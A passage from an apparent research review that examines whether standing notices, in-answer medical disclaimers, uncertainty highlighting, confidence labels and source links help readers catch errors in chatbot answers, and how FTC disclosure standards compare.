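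Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 percent of cases with the notice and 15.3 percent without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Applied to the 15.3 percent rate, that interval gives a range of about 8 to 32 percent. The results are therefore consistent with the notice either halving or doubling the rate at which people take advice, so "fail" in the paper's title is too strong.

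Kıyak and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, a scale on which 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a notice could hardly lower their trust further. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51 percent of those who did not see it (p = 0.059). The notice may have made some students think harder without changing their decisions.

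The trial measures how often students took the advice, but it can't measure how often they caught errors, because neither diagnosis was plainly wrong.

Plainly wrong advice can do damage even when people know that AI makes mistakes. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. About 70 percent of physicians in both groups consulted it, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial didn't test a notice, but one line of small print is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when a 20-hour course didn't.

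### An experiment in which a disclaimer helped

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave people advice that was sometimes wrong and found some benefit from a standing disclaimer. Their 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographed jars. After a first attempt at each question, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose good or bad advice at random and paid small bonuses for correct answers. About 100 participants saw the same disclaimer with every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and included a warning that the chatbot might not know the whole context.

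The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, it counts only people who adopted the chatbot's number almost exactly.

| Task and advice | Without disclaimer | With disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Logic, right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Jars, advice no better than their own estimate | 32% | 21% |
| Jars, advice better than their own estimate | 47% | 39% |

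On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice about a fifth less often and right advice slightly more often. The ratio of the right-advice rate to the wrong-advice rate rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. The study also tested highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, but the disclaimer was the only method with which people's confidence on these questions rose less after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

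In the harm formula, a fall of a fifth gives an n·c·k of 0.21, close to the 24 percent ceiling from the earlier guesses. The match is partly luck, and the conditions favoured the disclaimer because it was part of the advice, people saw it only four times, and they had already worked on each question themselves. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time and think it suits new or occasional users best.

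In the jar task, the disclaimer mainly made people follow advice less, whether it was good or bad. Suppose readers responded to 1,000 AI answers, 140 of them wrong, as these participants responded to advice. With the disclaimer, they would adopt about 15 fewer wrong answers and 69 fewer right ones, so they would lose more than four right answers for each wrong one they avoided. This loss is possible but not established, because the drop in following good advice was not statistically significant and the participants got bad advice far more than 14 percent of the time.

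If a disclaimer makes someone reread a logic question, they can find the mistake by thinking, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. The voter who reads "November 4" may have to check the date elsewhere. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions and asked participants not to use outside sources, so their best result comes from a task where checking is unusually easy. The benefit is probably smaller for factual errors.

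The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. Bo's participants followed wrong advice on the logic questions more than half the time, so a disclaimer had plenty of room to reduce overreliance. The medical students changed their minds in fewer than one case in six, which left less room for a disclaimer to help.

### Effects on time and trust

In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's notice more visible. People took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work, which the researchers interpret as better monitoring of their own thinking. But extra time doesn't guarantee better judgment. When Bo and colleagues withheld the final answer so that people had to work it out from the explanation, participants spent much longer on the advice but did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

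*Always Check Important Information!*, a 2025 paper by Angelica Lermann Henestrosa and Joachim Kimmerle, reports three experiments in which people judged scientific texts presented as the work of AI. The type of disclaimer made no difference to how they judged the text overall. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer had the same effect as none, but a disclaimer about AI's strengths and one about its limitations both made the text seem more credible. Readers may take an admission of limits as a sign of honesty. Henestrosa's 2025 dissertation, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, suggests that readers of science texts may not care much whether a person or an AI wrote them. If so, a notice about who wrote the text would have little effect.

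*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people by a school student, found that moving a caveat or putting it in bold had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. They rated that influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no caveat.

The 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues rates general warnings as the easiest measure for organisations to adopt, but the one with the weakest and most mixed results. It describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A voter could therefore agree that chatbots make things up and still act on a wrong election date from one.

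### Wording and timing

People prefer a notice that tells them to check AI answers to one that says AI can make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public service advertising. Respondents used one highlighter for words they liked or found helpful and another for words they didn't. "Verify the results" got four positive marks for every negative one, while "AI can make mistakes" got about one and a half positive marks for every negative one.

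Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid vague, repeated warnings and give clear advice on how to check answers. The recommendation to give clear advice is sensible. One respondent wanted to know "how they want us to double check", and the economist Joshua Gans has made the same complaint about chatbot notices. The recommendation against vague, repeated warnings needs more caution, because the survey measures what people like, and people may dislike a warning that makes them stop and think. Google also has an interest in the answer. Kelley and colleagues also advise companies to describe how their AI keeps improving, because respondents liked that too, but the experiments by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggest that such messages could make wrong answers more believable.

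Of the respondents who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they did it at least sometimes. About a quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or the links in the answer. Both figures are much higher than the 1 percent of visits in which people in the Pew panel clicked on a source in an AI Overview, although the survey covers all uses of AI and relies on respondents' memory. Eleven percent mentioned checking when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would not catch a plausible wrong date. Some people had stopped checking because the answers were usually right.

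Telling people specifically where a system goes wrong has better support than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which people received short descriptions of the kinds of case where an AI tended to fail. These people then detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in all three subject areas tested. A notice for voters could mention that chatbots often give last year's deadlines. In *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's one-line warning clearly inadequate after a lawyer had submitted invented cases to a court. He wanted tips to appear within the conversation.

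Evidence on timing comes mostly from designers' trials. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns people when a chatbot uses manipulative tactics. In an early version, the first warning sometimes appeared before participants had finished reading the answer it referred to. A permanent panel competed with the conversation for attention, and participants thought repeated warnings could become a burden. The designers removed the panel, kept one compulsory warning, delayed it to give people time to read the answer, and made later explanations optional.

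A delayed warning reaches the reader when she knows what the answer is, though she may already believe it. If the caveat comes at the start, she hasn't yet formed a belief, but it can't point to anything specific in the answer. No experiment seems to have shown people the same caveat before, during and after a wrong answer and compared how often they caught the error.

### Medical disclaimers inside the answers

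A chatbot can also put the caveat in its answer, for example by saying that it isn't a doctor. This kind of caveat gets bigger when the user enlarges the text, a screen reader reads it aloud with the answer, and the on-screen keyboard covers it only when it covers the answer too. Chatbots now include such caveats less often than they used to.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and early 2025 on 500 commonly searched medical questions, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model made clear that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

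The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the decline from it was uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2 percent of its answers. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in about 2 percent of answers. Disclaimer rates also varied oddly by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions, so the warfarin patient would hardly ever have seen one, even in 2022.

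Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6 to 1.05 percent, but the second figure doesn't fit their other results. In 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers with 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type, so the four models tested that year should average about 10 percent. Sharma and colleagues also found that models with more accurate diagnoses included fewer disclaimers. Leaving out the disclaimer could make sense for a single answer, but it gives readers less warning about the errors that remain.

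The earlier study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and models now seem to give that advice instead. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11 percent contained a disclaimer that the AI wasn't qualified, but 85 percent recommended consulting a professional. Disclaimers appeared in 14 percent of answers to questions from a patient or relative, and in 6 percent of answers to questions written as a clinician would write them. We can't tell from the 11 percent whether disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because the two studies used different questions and definitions.

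The change may be an improvement for most readers. They learn nothing new from "I am not a doctor", while "ask your pharmacist" directs them to someone who can correct the mistake. But it has the same weakness as Google's defence of its health summaries, because readers have less reason to follow the advice if the error makes their problem look harmless.

Both studies sent questions through the companies' developer interfaces, so they don't cover the standing notices on the chat screen or any instructions a company adds in its own app.

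Companies have given little explanation for the decline in disclaimers. In O'Donnell's 2025 MIT Technology Review article, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says he thinks companies competing for users may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. According to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the industry, OpenAI's Karan Singhal denied speculation that ChatGPT's rules on professional advice had changed. He wrote that the model's behaviour was the same and that it had never been a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, while OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

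None of this explains the figures. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may put fluent conversation and engagement first, but can't confirm this because the companies don't publish how they train for safety. Kelley's survey suggests a simpler motive, that people find such reminders unhelpful.

### The case for keeping the notice

A standing notice costs a company almost nothing. Because it doesn't rely on software to pick out risky answers, it also covers dangerous ones that such software would miss. In Bo's experiment, people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those without it. If a notice helped readers catch only 2 percent of errors, they would still catch about three in every 1,000 answers at the voting error rate.

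The notice burdens readers slightly more than the company because it stays on screen and takes up space, especially for those who enlarge their text. A company can also use the notice as an excuse not to build a better safeguard against overreliance. In that case, the lack of a better safeguard could do more harm than the notice prevents.

The notice is also accurate, and some people still need it. In Kelley's survey, 70 percent thought AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but 20 percent thought it did so rarely or never. People who found AI very useful were much less likely than others to think it often makes mistakes, and they are probably among its heaviest users. The reminder adds little for the 70 percent, but it is new information for the others, at least the first few times they see it.

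How honest the notice is depends on what else the company tells people. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* notes that OpenAI advertised "Instant Answers" in app stores while the chat screen warned of inaccuracies. TechSpot reports that Microsoft's terms of use say Copilot is for entertainment only and tell people not to rely on it for important decisions. That caveat is much stronger than "can make mistakes", but few users are likely to open the terms.

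Several of Kelley's respondents asked how often the AI is wrong and on which subjects, but none of these notices includes this information. Companies would have to measure it, and a single percentage for all subjects would mislead people. But even an experienced user would learn something new from a notice such as "about one in seven answers on voting rules was wrong in October".

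## Marks and sources placed inside the answer

Even a notice that gives the error rate for voting questions doesn't show the voter which sentence is wrong. Marks of doubt and source links are attached to particular claims. A mark of doubt, such as a coloured background behind words that software rates as unreliable, shows readers where to check, so it should raise c, the share of readers who check. A link to a page that should support the claim also gives readers something to check against, so it could raise k, the share of checks that find the error.

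### Coloured numbers in a search tool

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested marks on people who were choosing cars. In the first experiment, which had no marks, 90 Americans looked at five pairs of SUVs and judged which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 for those with the search engine, and enjoyed the work more. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90 percent of the time.

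The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the figure with the seats folded down. With the search engine, 93 percent still chose the right car, but with the AI tool only 47 percent did. Of the 51 people with the tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it, did not catch the error, and chose the wrong car. The other 24 got correct figures, often because they worded the question differently. Overall, people with the tool rated it as reliable as the other group rated the search engine.

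In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool on two easy pairs and then a hard one. One group saw the measurements in the answers highlighted in green if the model was confident and in red if it wasn't. Another group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw plain text. On the hard pair, 26 percent chose correctly with plain text, 58 percent with both colours and 53 percent with red alone.

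The colours worked because they led people to ask again. Among those who had put the whole comparison into one question, 15 of 31 in the coloured groups asked a useful follow-up on the hard pair, compared with 2 of 19 in the plain group. The colours also led to a few unnecessary checks. On an easy pair, where the first answer was right, 5 of 24 people in the coloured groups asked again, which took a little extra time but didn't make their choices worse.

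The set-up favoured the marks in two ways. The researchers chose a question on which the model was both unsure and likely to be wrong, so red usually marked a real error. They also gave the model the true measurements from the second question onwards, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure, and k was close to 1. By contrast, a voter who asks a chatbot twice about Election Day may get the same wrong date both times. Even with these advantages, more than four in ten people who saw coloured answers chose the wrong car.

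### How software estimates doubt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Spatharioti and colleagues used these probabilities to choose the colours. For a measurement of 47.2, they looked up the probability the model had assigned to "47" and coloured the number red if that probability was 50 percent or less. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already calculated the probabilities, but a company has to make them available. The researchers went back to the older GPT-3 for the second experiment because they couldn't get the probabilities for GPT-3.5.

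*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three other methods. Software can prompt the model to state its confidence. It can generate several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree. Or it can examine activity inside the model that tends to accompany uncertainty.

All of these methods measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is false. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on a system that estimates doubt phrase by phrase, reports that agreement-based measures assign the least doubt to confident errors, which the model repeats in every attempt. Arizona's outdated signature deadline could easily be one of these errors if a chatbot learned the old rule from thousands of pages.

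Software can instead compare each sentence with a source document, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews. This can catch errors the model is confident about, provided the document is correct and current. Software can also predict where people will find mistakes. In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Spatharioti and colleagues, highlighting the parts of AI-written code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts the model was least sure of. Similarly, a chatbot could mark every election deadline, because deadlines are often out of date even when the model is confident.

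Marks on the sentences in an answer cannot show what the answer leaves out. Some replies in the voting audit were correct on the main point but omitted something the voter needed, and no sentence in those replies may have deserved a mark.

### Highlighting suspected errors

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) compared marks with different amounts of detail in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people each read 80 AI answers about the internal affairs of invented companies, so nobody could already know the facts. The researchers had planted an error in many of the answers. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each answer and could open the company documents with a button.

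| What the answer showed | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| One colour on suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for sentences that contradicted the documents and sentences the documents didn't support | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a short explanation of each mark | 86.9% |

Only the difference between no marks and one colour was clearly more than chance. Participants still ranked the version with explanations most useful. They opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers with that version, compared with about 12 with two colours alone. That difference may be chance, but several participants wrote that the explanations saved them effort, and skipping the documents is one way to save effort.

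In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred answers that coloured every phrase to show how factual it was. The researchers had written the scores by hand, so the result shows what people prefer when the marks are reliable.

Marks also leave people to decide what to do next. Mei and colleagues built an interface that ranks the doubtful passages, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what the reader could do about it. When 18 people had limited time to check long answers, they worked more efficiently with this interface than with ordinary confidence marks, and found the work less demanding.

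### False alarms from the software

Kamei and colleagues used GPT-5 to find the suspect sentences. It marked all 104 faulty sentences in their material, but also 19 of the 501 sound ones. That false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent is low, but the conditions were favourable because GPT-5 had also written the material. About one in six sentences was faulty, which is unusually high. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the marks will be wrong.

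Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 voting answers of six sentences each, and 140 of them contain one false sentence. A detector as good as this one would mark all 140. It would also mark at least one sentence in about 178 of the 860 correct answers, because any of the six sentences could set off a false alarm. Of the 318 marked answers, 44 percent would contain a false sentence.

The marks would be very useful even though more than half of the marked answers would be correct. Under the earlier guesses, a reader needs nine checks to find one error when choosing answers at random, but only about three when checking marked answers. Readers would also learn that a mark is worth following up, which they can't learn from a notice that appears under every answer.

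The harm from false alarms depends on how people respond. Spatharioti's participants asked again, which takes little effort, but someone who can't easily check may reject the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. A voter who sees the right deadline in amber and gives up on voting is harmed as much as one who believed the wrong date.

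### Errors without a mark

Marks on some sentences can change how people read the others. When some items have warnings, people tend to think the items without warnings are more accurate than they really are, which misinformation researchers call the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, suggests that readers may assume that text without a highlight has no problems. *SpanUQ* raises the same concern about AI answers, since a reader may assume that somebody has checked the unmarked text.

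Readers are right to trust unmarked text somewhat more. If the detector in the voting example missed three errors in ten, about 40 of the roughly 720 unmarked answers would be wrong. That is about 6 percent, compared with 14 percent of all answers. Readers would still be wrong to assume that every unmarked answer is correct, particularly on questions about medicines.

People who miss an error in a model's reasoning can trust the model about as much as people who read reasoning without errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. The average trust rating was 1.99 among those who spotted the error, 3.12 among those who missed it, and 3.23 among those who read reasoning without errors.

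Kamei and colleagues then gave their participants 20 more answers and reversed the marks on ten of them. Participants answered 90.0 percent of the quiz questions correctly when the marks were right and 78.6 percent when they were reversed, which is close to what people had scored without any marks. However, the two sets contained different answers, and everyone did this part last, when they may have been tired. The researchers had also told participants that the marks could be wrong and encouraged them to open the documents, advice that users of a commercial chatbot may not get or may forget.

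Marks that signal support could do more damage than marks of doubt when they are wrong. A green background on a false number signals that the number is sound, and in Spatharioti's experiment adding green to red brought little extra benefit. Highlighted Chain of Thought colours the facts in a question and the matching parts of the answer to show what the answer is based on. *HoT* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that such highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. It tested having a second model rate each highlight so that the interface could fade the doubtful ones. The second model rated 79.2 percent of the highlights in correct answers as high confidence, but also 73.0 percent of those in wrong answers, so most highlights in wrong answers would have stayed bright.

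Designers can try to weaken the implied truth effect by showing fewer marks, or by showing them only after people have read the text. *Iffy-Or-Not* proposes both, but warns that people who have already formed a belief resist correction. An experiment on this effect in AI answers would need at least two groups who see the same unmarked error, one with marks elsewhere in the answer and one without. No such experiment seems to have been published.

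### Confidence as a label, a number or a phrase

A chatbot can also state its confidence in the answer as a whole. Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta at the time, showed each of 5,151 American adults a picture of a smartphone chat in which a chatbot answered a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw some sign of confidence, such as "high confidence", "30%" or a sentence suggesting they double-check.

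Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a sign of confidence, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the sign and the answer's actual accuracy had equally small effects on the ratings. After learning that an answer was wrong, people lost more trust in the chatbot if the answer had been marked as high confidence.

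The effect may be small partly because people don't agree on what confidence means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had done the checking, and said "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". For a reader like her, the label lowers c.

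A phrase may be easier to interpret than a number. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, though the size of the effect depended on the exact phrase. Labels, numbers and phrases have an advantage over coloured marks because they are ordinary text, which a screen reader speaks.

### Explanations, contradictions and links

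Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how links affect people's answers when the AI is wrong. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each one and was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants then gave their own answers.

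The last column of the table combines the two before it, using the 14 percent error rate for voting answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions if 14% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 61% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 70% |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% | 72% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit for wrong answers. People were therefore most likely to catch an error when they had links without an explanation.

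At realistic error rates, an explanation with links leads to more correct decisions than links alone. Links alone do better only when the AI is wrong more than 43 percent of the time. That calculation treats rejecting a right answer as equally bad as accepting a wrong one, which is reasonable for a quiz. At an error rate of 14 percent, links alone become the better choice once accepting a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A warfarin patient's question about ibuprofen probably meets that condition, unlike a question about a film's release date.

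Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, it answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People rejected 30 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17 percent of those with consistent ones. Contradictions are therefore a useful clue, although people still accepted most of the answers that contained them. Phone users can easily miss this clue if the app shows only the first sentence, because they see the "yes" without the populations.

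Kim's participants clicked at least one link in 26 percent of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the answer was wrong, people rejected it 37 percent of the time if they had clicked and 24 percent if they hadn't. The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, so bad sources don't explain why so many people who clicked still accepted the error. Some may have skimmed the page or missed the relevant fact.

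These figures test the guesses for c and k in the harm formula. A c of about 25 percent is near the guess of 30, but a k of 37 percent is less than half the guess of 80. With the measured values, readers would catch 13 of 140 errors, whereas the guesses give 34 even if every reader notices the caveat. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so k should be higher for something like an election date, which a good page states plainly. However, people who click may be more doubtful from the start, in which case the links explain only part of the 37 percent.

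A link can make checking easier if it leads to the exact passage. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes an interface that connects each phrase of an AI summary to the matching words in the original document. When the summary contained an error, people answered questions about it correctly 70 percent of the time with these connections and 12.5 percent without them. They also took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. People did no worse with the connections when the summary was accurate. But the participants had the original document at hand and a question to answer about it, unlike a voter reading about Election Day.

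### Where the sources appear

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined how nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, presented sources in July 2025. All nine put references inside the text, six also used a sidebar and five listed sources at the foot of the answer. Seven showed details when the user hovered (held the mouse pointer) over a reference. The average number of sources per answer ranged from 2.1 in DeepSeek to 10 in Claude.

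Ouyang and Narechania then asked 12 students to use all nine products and judge how accurate the answers were. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over only about 22 percent of the references and clicked on about 12 percent in ChatGPT, which had the highest rates. Satisfaction was high for nearly every product, including some with poor references.

He and Liu ran two larger experiments to find out which layout works best. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), 394 Americans talked with a chatbot about a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Four groups saw sources in different layouts, and a fifth saw none. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) used the same four layouts with 372 participants and required each essay to cite at least four sources.

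| Layout | Where the sources are | Hovers on source cards per person, 2025 | Hovers on source cards per person, 2026 | Time reading opened sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed list | Behind a "Used Sources" button above the answer | 3.8 | 5.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a card that appears when the pointer is on a reference | 5.2 | 6.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In cards below the answer | 26.7 | 26.0 | 41 seconds |
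| Sidebar | In cards beside the sentences that cite them | 24.0 | 33.1 | 52 seconds |

Cards that are always visible get far more hovers, but part of the difference is probably accidental. For example, the pointer has to cross the footer cards on its way from the answer to the text box. People with the collapsed list hovered least but spent the most time reading, and they seem to have opened the list intending to use it. People with the hover card spent the least time reading, perhaps because the preview satisfied them, as intended.

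Over a conversation of at least four questions, participants in the 2025 study averaged less than one click on a source in every layout, from 0.32 with the hover card to 0.85 with the collapsed list. Members of the Pew panel also hardly ever clicked on a source in an AI Overview. The 2026 figures are less typical of ordinary use because participants had to cite sources.

In the 2025 study, people who saw the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the claim they were discussing than people who saw no sources. He and Liu suggest that sources always in view make a chatbot more persuasive. This was the only significant result of the eight they report for agreement, so it could be chance. If the effect is real, it would also apply to wrong answers, because a list of respectable titles looks the same beside a false sentence as a true one. In the 2026 study, layout made no significant difference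 to trust.

The sidebar did help people handle many sources. He and Liu used a language model to score the 2026 essays for critical thinking. People with the sidebar scored lower than people with the collapsed list when the chatbot cited few sources, and higher when it cited many. Based on their figures, the crossover was at very roughly 18 citations in the whole conversation, and the average was 26. The sidebar may have made sources easier to compare by showing several at once.

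Neither experiment contained planted errors, so the results don't show how often people catch them. The topics were matters of opinion, and a good essay about health care doesn't show that its writer would have noticed a wrong date.

### The same devices on a phone

Phones have no mouse pointer, so readers can't hover over a reference number to preview its source, as they could on a desktop with seven of the nine chatbots. An app can make the first tap open a preview, so that reaching the page takes a second tap, or open the page directly, so that the reader has to leave the answer to learn anything about the source. Either way, checking a source takes at least one deliberate tap on a number that is small for a fingertip.

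A phone has no room for a sidebar either. If the screen fits 42 characters per line, a sidebar a quarter of its width would hold about ten, too few for fluent reading. An app could instead slide a panel of sources over the answer, but this would lose the sidebar's main advantage, which is that the reader can see the claim and the source together. The reader would have to remember one while reading the other.

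The footer works on a phone but becomes very long. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in July 2025. At four lines per card, the cards would fill 38 lines, which is more than one screen at the default text size and several screens at 200 percent. Readers would have to scroll past them to reach any caveat below. The collapsed list avoids this, but on a phone it has the same weakness as the "Show more" button, because people who think they have their answer won't press it.

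Coloured marks are less affected by a small screen because they need no extra space and stay with the sentence when the reader scrolls or enlarges the text. But if the reason for a mark appears only on hover, phone users see the colour but not the reason.

No published experiment seems to have compared source layouts on phones or counted the errors that phone users catch with and without marks. He and Liu's 2026 participants worked on a wide screen with the chat beside their essay, and Ouyang and Narechania recorded only mouse movements. Warren and colleagues came closest by showing participants pictures of a phone, but these were static, so participants could not tap a source or check an answer. The researchers measured only participants' opinions.

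Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred a list that unfolds inside the conversation to a pop-up panel. They also liked short quotations from the source because these saved them from having to open the page. An unfolding list keeps the claim in view and works by touch. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which such lists made people more likely to use the evidence when judging whether a claim was true.

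Phone users can't hover over a citation, but this may matter less than the hover counts suggest. In He and Liu's 2026 experiment, the people who read sources longest had the collapsed list, which opens with a click and could also open with a tap. However, they had to cite four sources and had watched a video explaining where to find them. A voter checking a date on her phone doesn't have to cite anything, and may never learn that the button opens a list of sources.

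## What the law requires of a visible warning

A company that puts its sources behind a button and its error warning under the text box is probably not breaking any disclosure law. The main American and European rules are detailed about how to display a warning, but they concern advertisements, disclosure that AI is involved, or access for disabled people. None requires a chatbot company to warn readers that an answer may be wrong. Most companies do so anyway, and courts have begun to decide what legal effect the warning has.

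### The FTC's test for advertisements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to add a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure when a claim would mislead people without it. Its staff guide *.com Disclosures* (2013) applies this standard to screens. No particular type size or position is enough on its own, because the test is whether people get the information.

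The 2000 edition of the guide called for a disclosure near the claim and, where feasible, on the same screen. The 2013 edition calls for it "as close as possible" to the claim, in a layout that doesn't make people scroll to find it, according to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Has Released New Guidance*. The agency prefers advertisers to build the limit into the claim itself rather than disclose it separately, according to Next TV's *FTC Updates Online Ad Guides for Mobile Platforms*. An AI answer that followed this preference would read "Most adults can take ibuprofen, but not with blood thinners," instead of giving an unqualified answer with a notice underneath.

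When the FTC announced the guide, it stressed that the same law covers desktop computers, phones, television and radio, so a small screen doesn't excuse an unclear disclosure. mobiForge's *Websites must be mobile-friendly to comply with FTC's new digital advertising guidelines* explains that phone users may miss a disclosure in a column beside the claim because they would have to scroll sideways to see it. Under the guide, advertisers who can't make a disclosure clear on a device shouldn't advertise there. The guide also discourages them from putting essential health and safety information behind a link, and advises those who do use links to track how many people click.

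The FTC adopted stricter wording in 2023, when it revised its endorsement guides to define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and, online, unavoidable. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's checklist, adds that the more a disclosure changes the main message, the more prominent it has to be.

The table applies these tests to two caveats on AI answers.

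| FTC test | Google's health disclaimer, as reported in February 2026 | A notice fixed below a chatbot's text box |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the claim | No, it came after the full overview | Only by chance |
| Visible without scrolling | No, and readers first had to press "Show more" | Usually |
| Easy to notice | No, the type was smaller and lighter | Rarely, as the type is usually small and pale |
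| Unavoidable | No | No, readers can ignore it |
| Easy to understand | Yes, but the sentence about mistakes came last | Yes |

This is only an analogy, because AI answers, such as a reply to a warfarin patient asking about ibuprofen, aren't normally advertisements. The FTC's rules apply more directly to how a company markets its chatbot. If a company advertised its answers as reliable, a disclosure could limit that claim, but it couldn't make a false claim lawful.

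### Spoken and written risks in drug advertisements

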